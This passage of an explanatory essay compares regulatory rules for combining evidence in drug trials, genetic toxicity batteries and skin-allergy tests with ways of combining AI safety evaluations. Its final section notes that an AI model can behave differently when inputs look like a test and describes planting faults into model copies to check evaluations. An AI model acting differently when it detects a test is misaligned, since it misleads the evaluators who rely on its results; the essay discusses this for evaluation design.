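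Pawel and colleagues also calculate the effect estimate each rule gives when the drug's true effect differs between the two trials. As the trials get larger, the estimates from the two-trials rule and Pearson's method approach the smaller effect, those from Fisher's and Tippett's methods approach the larger one, and the meta-analysis estimate approaches a weighted average of the two. A regulator who wants proof of benefit in both settings has reason to look at the smaller effect. An evaluator looking for faults in an AI model usually cares more about the highest unsafe rate, which favours Fisher's or Tippett's method.

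Requiring "at least two" successful trials also lets a company improve its odds by running more of them. If it ran five trials of a useless drug, it would get at least two successes 0.6% of the time, almost ten times as often as if it ran only two. Regulators can prevent this only if they see every trial. FDA's draft guideline *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) warns that a trial ruling out any meaningful benefit could cast doubt on successful ones unless there is a compelling explanation.

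### The FDA's move to one trial

Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to accept one well-controlled trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that this would be the default. They wrote that the agency might still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism was unclear or the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

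The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs changed policy more than practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites an estimate that 66% of the new molecular entities approved by the agency's drug centre in 2024 relied on a single trial. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials still objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

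The draft guideline followed in June and is more demanding than the announcement. The FDA generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence from related trials or a single trial that is "highly persuasive", with a meaningful outcome and consistent results across groups of patients. A significance level of 0.025 may be too lenient for a single trial, it adds, if there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. The FDA also removed an earlier discussion of one trial as the equivalent of two, because it may have caused confusion. It marked the draft "Not for implementation" and closed comments on 22 September. Clinical Supply Leader's 3 December column, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, describes a change in the agency's default practice with no change in the law. It also reports that European regulators accept single trials only with exceptionally compelling results,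 and that their leaders argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

Prasad and Makary's best argument is that two trials can share a defect. If both use an outdated comparison treatment or a doubtful outcome measure, success in both proves little, just as five evaluations with the same faulty judge can all be wrong. That is a reason to improve the trials, but it doesn't make one trial as informative as two. In a trial with 90% power, a drug that works is 36 times as likely to succeed as one that doesn't (0.90/0.025). Confirmatory evidence would have to be about that strong to replace a successful second trial, and its strength is hard to calculate when it comes from an animal model or a plausible mechanism.

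A larger single trial with a stricter threshold can give the same statistical protection as two trials. At a significance level of 0.000625, one trial would match the false-approval rate and the 81% power of the two trials above with about 20% fewer patients in total. It would not protect against a mistake specific to that trial, which a second team with different patients might expose.

Regulators can only partly check whether these decisions were right. Wide use sometimes reveals that an approved drug is ineffective or dangerous, and Prasad and Makary acknowledge that this has happened to numerous products under the two-trial default. Wide use can also confirm that a drug works, as when national death rates changed dramatically after doctors adopted the cancer drug imatinib. But rejected drugs do not go into general use, so regulators can learn little this way about how many effective drugs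 the two-trial default kept from patients.

### One positive genetic toxicity test

Genetic toxicity tests check for damage to DNA or chromosomes, which can cause cancer. No single test detects every chemical that does this, so regulators usually require a battery of tests. *Correlation between the results of in vitro and in vivo chromosomal damage* describes the standard battery: a test for mutations in bacteria, a test for mutations or chromosome damage in cultured mammalian cells, and a test for chromosome damage in the bone marrow of live rodents. The first two are in vitro tests, which use cells outside an animal. If any in vitro test is positive, toxicologists often follow up with further animal studies.

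Kirkland and colleagues (2005) compared the results of a battery of three in vitro tests with rodent cancer data on more than 700 chemicals. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that the battery detected 93% of the carcinogens. But about 80% of the 177 non-carcinogens were also positive in at least one test, so the battery's specificity, the share of non-carcinogens it cleared, was only about 20%.

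A positive battery result was therefore almost no evidence of danger, because carcinogens were only 1.16 times as likely as non-carcinogens to test positive. Passing every test was more informative, since about 20% of the non-carcinogens did so, compared with 7% of the carcinogens. If 100 of 1,000 chemicals were carcinogens, the battery would flag 813 chemicals, of which 93 (11%) would be carcinogens. It would clear the other 187, of which about 4% would be carcinogens.

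Requiring more positive tests would not have solved the problem. If the three tests were independent and equally good, each would have to flag 59% of carcinogens and 42% of non-carcinogens to produce the battery's results.

| Positive tests required | Carcinogens flagged | Non-carcinogens flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% | 80% |
| 2 of 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 of 3 | 20% | 7% |

A majority rule would miss more than a third of the carcinogens and still flag more than a third of the harmless chemicals. These figures are only illustrative because the real tests are neither equal nor independent, but they show that the main weakness was in the tests.

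Many of the false positives were also real effects rather than chance results. A chemical can disturb cells in a dish, or damage something other than their DNA, without causing cancer in an animal. Some laboratories made such results more common by using rodent cell lines or unsuitable measures of cell death. A stricter significance level would not remove an effect that appears in every repeat of the test. Experts at a 2006 workshop instead recommended cells with working DNA repair, lower maximum doses and a lower limit on cell damage. AI evaluators face a similar problem when an attack that no ordinary user would attempt reliably produces an unsafe answer, because the relevance of that result depends on who will use the model and how.

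### Following up a positive result

Animal studies can separate relevant positive results from misleading ones. *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites* (Fowler, Bearzatto and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 study reports on 18 pesticides and related materials. Every positive in vitro result had led to animal studies, and in the final assessment none of those studies confirmed the result. Five materials had undergone two different tests for mutations in mammalian cells. The mouse lymphoma assay was positive for all five and the other test for none, although one of its results was equivocal.

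This does not show that such positives are always false. Most of Fowler's team work for pesticide companies, and the team asked companies for cases with a positive or equivocal result in a mammalian-cell mutation test. Negative animal studies are also weaker evidence than a known cancer outcome. The sample illustrates how many animal studies a poor first test can lead to, but it cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

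The follow-up test can also miss carcinogens. The European Food Safety Authority's *Clarification of some aspects related to genotoxicity assessment* cites an analysis of rodent carcinogens that the bone-marrow test had not clearly detected. An older follow-up test, which measures DNA repair, detected only 7 of 41. A test for mutations in genetically modified rodents detected more than half of the carcinogens it was used on, and the comet assay, which measures breaks in DNA, detected about 90%.

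A regulator who restricts a chemical only after a positive follow-up test in effect requires two positive results in sequence instead of one. If the first stage catches 93% of carcinogens and the second catches 90% of those, 84% remain flagged. If the second stage catches only 17% (7 of 41), 16% remain flagged. The follow-up rates come from carcinogens that are hard to detect, so real losses may be smaller. An AI evaluator who reruns a failed evaluation to check whether the fault is real also risks dismissing a real fault. The second evaluation therefore needs more prompts than the first, or more realistic ones.

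Later guidance kept the rule that a single positive result needs an explanation, but changed the tests. In most cases, regulators of medicines, cosmetics and food accepted two in vitro tests, without the separate test for mutations in mammalian cells. Fowler and colleagues report that in a larger analysis the other two tests were enough to detect carcinogens that act by damaging DNA, and gave fewer false positives. European pesticide rules still require three tests for breakdown products in groundwater. In 2006 toxicologists also set a minimum effect size for the mouse lymphoma assay, so a statistically significant increase alone is not enough for a positive result.

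The one-positive rule suits this first stage because a missed carcinogen could harm many people, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes money, time and laboratory animals. The tests also detect different kinds of damage, so a negative result on one does not cancel a positive result on another. Both reasons apply to AI models, and following up a failed evaluation costs far less than an animal study.

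### Two of three tests for skin allergy

Skin sensitisation is the process by which skin contact with a chemical makes someone allergic to it. Toxicologists long relied on animal tests to detect it, especially the local lymph node assay, which measures how immune cells multiply in mice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets standards for chemical testing, now has a guideline with three procedures for combining non-animal tests, one of which is a two-of-three rule.

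As Casati, Asturiol and colleagues (2022), in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*, explain, the three tests follow successive steps in the process:

| Step | What happens in the body | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chemical binds to proteins in the skin | How much it reacts with short artificial proteins |
| 2 | Skin cells respond to the stress | Whether a stress-response gene switches on in cultured skin cells |
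| 3 | Immune cells become active | Whether markers of activation increase on cultured immune cells |

*Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* places the mouse test at the fourth step, when the activated immune system produces more lymphocytes. A chemical that causes an allergy should normally trigger all of these steps, so the three tests check for nearly the same property. If they disagree, it is therefore more likely that one test is wrong. A majority rule depends on this condition, which AI evaluations for different harms do not meet.

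The laboratory runs any two of the three tests and accepts the result if they agree. It runs the third only if they disagree. This always gives the same classification as a majority of three, because a third test cannot overturn two that agree. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the rule would be right about 90% of the time and the laboratory would need the third test in 32% of cases.

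The guideline also deals with results close to a threshold. In the first test, for instance, a chemical counts as positive if it uses up more than 6.38% of the artificial proteins on average. Experts used the variation in earlier studies to set a borderline range around each threshold. The rule gives a high-confidence classification only if two tests agree and both results lie outside those ranges. Otherwise the toxicologist needs more evidence. A majority flag for AI models could also use borderline ranges, so that one relabelled answer would not decide the outcome.

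To measure accuracy, the experts assembled 168 chemicals with a clear result in mice, 135 of them sensitisers and 33 not. They also collected skin tests on people, which gave a clear result for 66 chemicals. Casati and colleagues report the accuracy of the OECD procedures as ranges that cover the two-of-three rule and two scoring systems. All the figures are for high-confidence classifications only. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of sensitisers and non-sensitisers classified correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

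| Compared with | Sensitisers identified | Non-sensitisers cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse results | 82–93% | 67–85% | 80–84% |
| Human results | 89–94% | 44–88% | 69–88% |

The mouse test had a balanced accuracy of 58% against the human results, so all three procedures did at least as well as the test they were meant to replace. But the human comparison is much less certain than it appears in the table, because the data included at most 11 non-sensitisers and a single chemical changes the share of them cleared by at least nine percentage points.

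The mouse test's poor performance also affects the first row. When a cell test and the mouse test disagree, the mouse test may be wrong, particularly for fat-soluble chemicals, where it produces more false positives. A rule judged against the mouse test can therefore score well partly by making the same errors.

Some chemicals cause allergies only after air or the body's enzymes change them, and cell tests can miss these. The set contained 29 chemicals thought to be of this kind. The two-of-three rule had a sensitivity of 83% for them and left six unresolved, whereas the scoring systems identified essentially all of them. Tests that follow the same process can therefore miss the same chemicals, and a majority vote does not correct this.

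Regulators have reason to care about both errors here, because a missed sensitiser can give consumers or workers a lasting allergy and a false alarm can restrict a useful product. A rule between "any positive" and "all positive" is therefore reasonable, and regulators can use the reference data to check whether it works. They still differ on whether to accept it. *Application of Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitization to Agrochemical Products* notes that US and European guidance included the rule at a time when the United Kingdom did not accept it.

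### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Unlike a chemical, whose structure is the same in every test, an AI model can behave differently when its inputs look like a test, and its developer may replace it within months. Even in toxicology, a rule's accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of product. *A proposed evaluation of new approach methodologies for dermal toxicity assessment* treats it as an open question whether the two-of-three rule works for mixtures of plant substances, because toxicologists developed and validated it mainly on single chemicals. Error rates measured on one generation of AI models would need at least as much checking before being applied to the next.

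AI evaluators also lack an agreed outcome to predict. The genetic toxicity study could compare its test results with whether a chemical caused cancer in rodents, and the skin studies could compare theirs with whether it caused an allergy. For an AI model, "unsafe" covers many different harms, and the tolerable rate depends on the harm and on who has access, so a reference set for fraud would be of little use in checking tests for weapons risks.

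The most serious gap is the lack of models that independent evidence has shown to be safe or unsafe. Kirkland and colleagues could measure the 80% false-positive rate only because they already had 177 known non-carcinogens. For a rule that caught all of 135 known sensitisers, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 2.2%. For an AI rule that caught all of ten known unsafe models, it would be 26%, even if those ten were a fair sample of unsafe models.

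Incidents after release can supply some labels, but these are incomplete, like the record of approved drugs. They reveal faults in models that passed, usually only the faults that someone notices, and they cannot show which blocked models would have been harmless. Developers can also test the battery by training known faults into copies of a model and checking whether the tests find them. Failure to find a planted fault would be a clear warning. Success would be weaker evidence that the battery works, because a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed in training.
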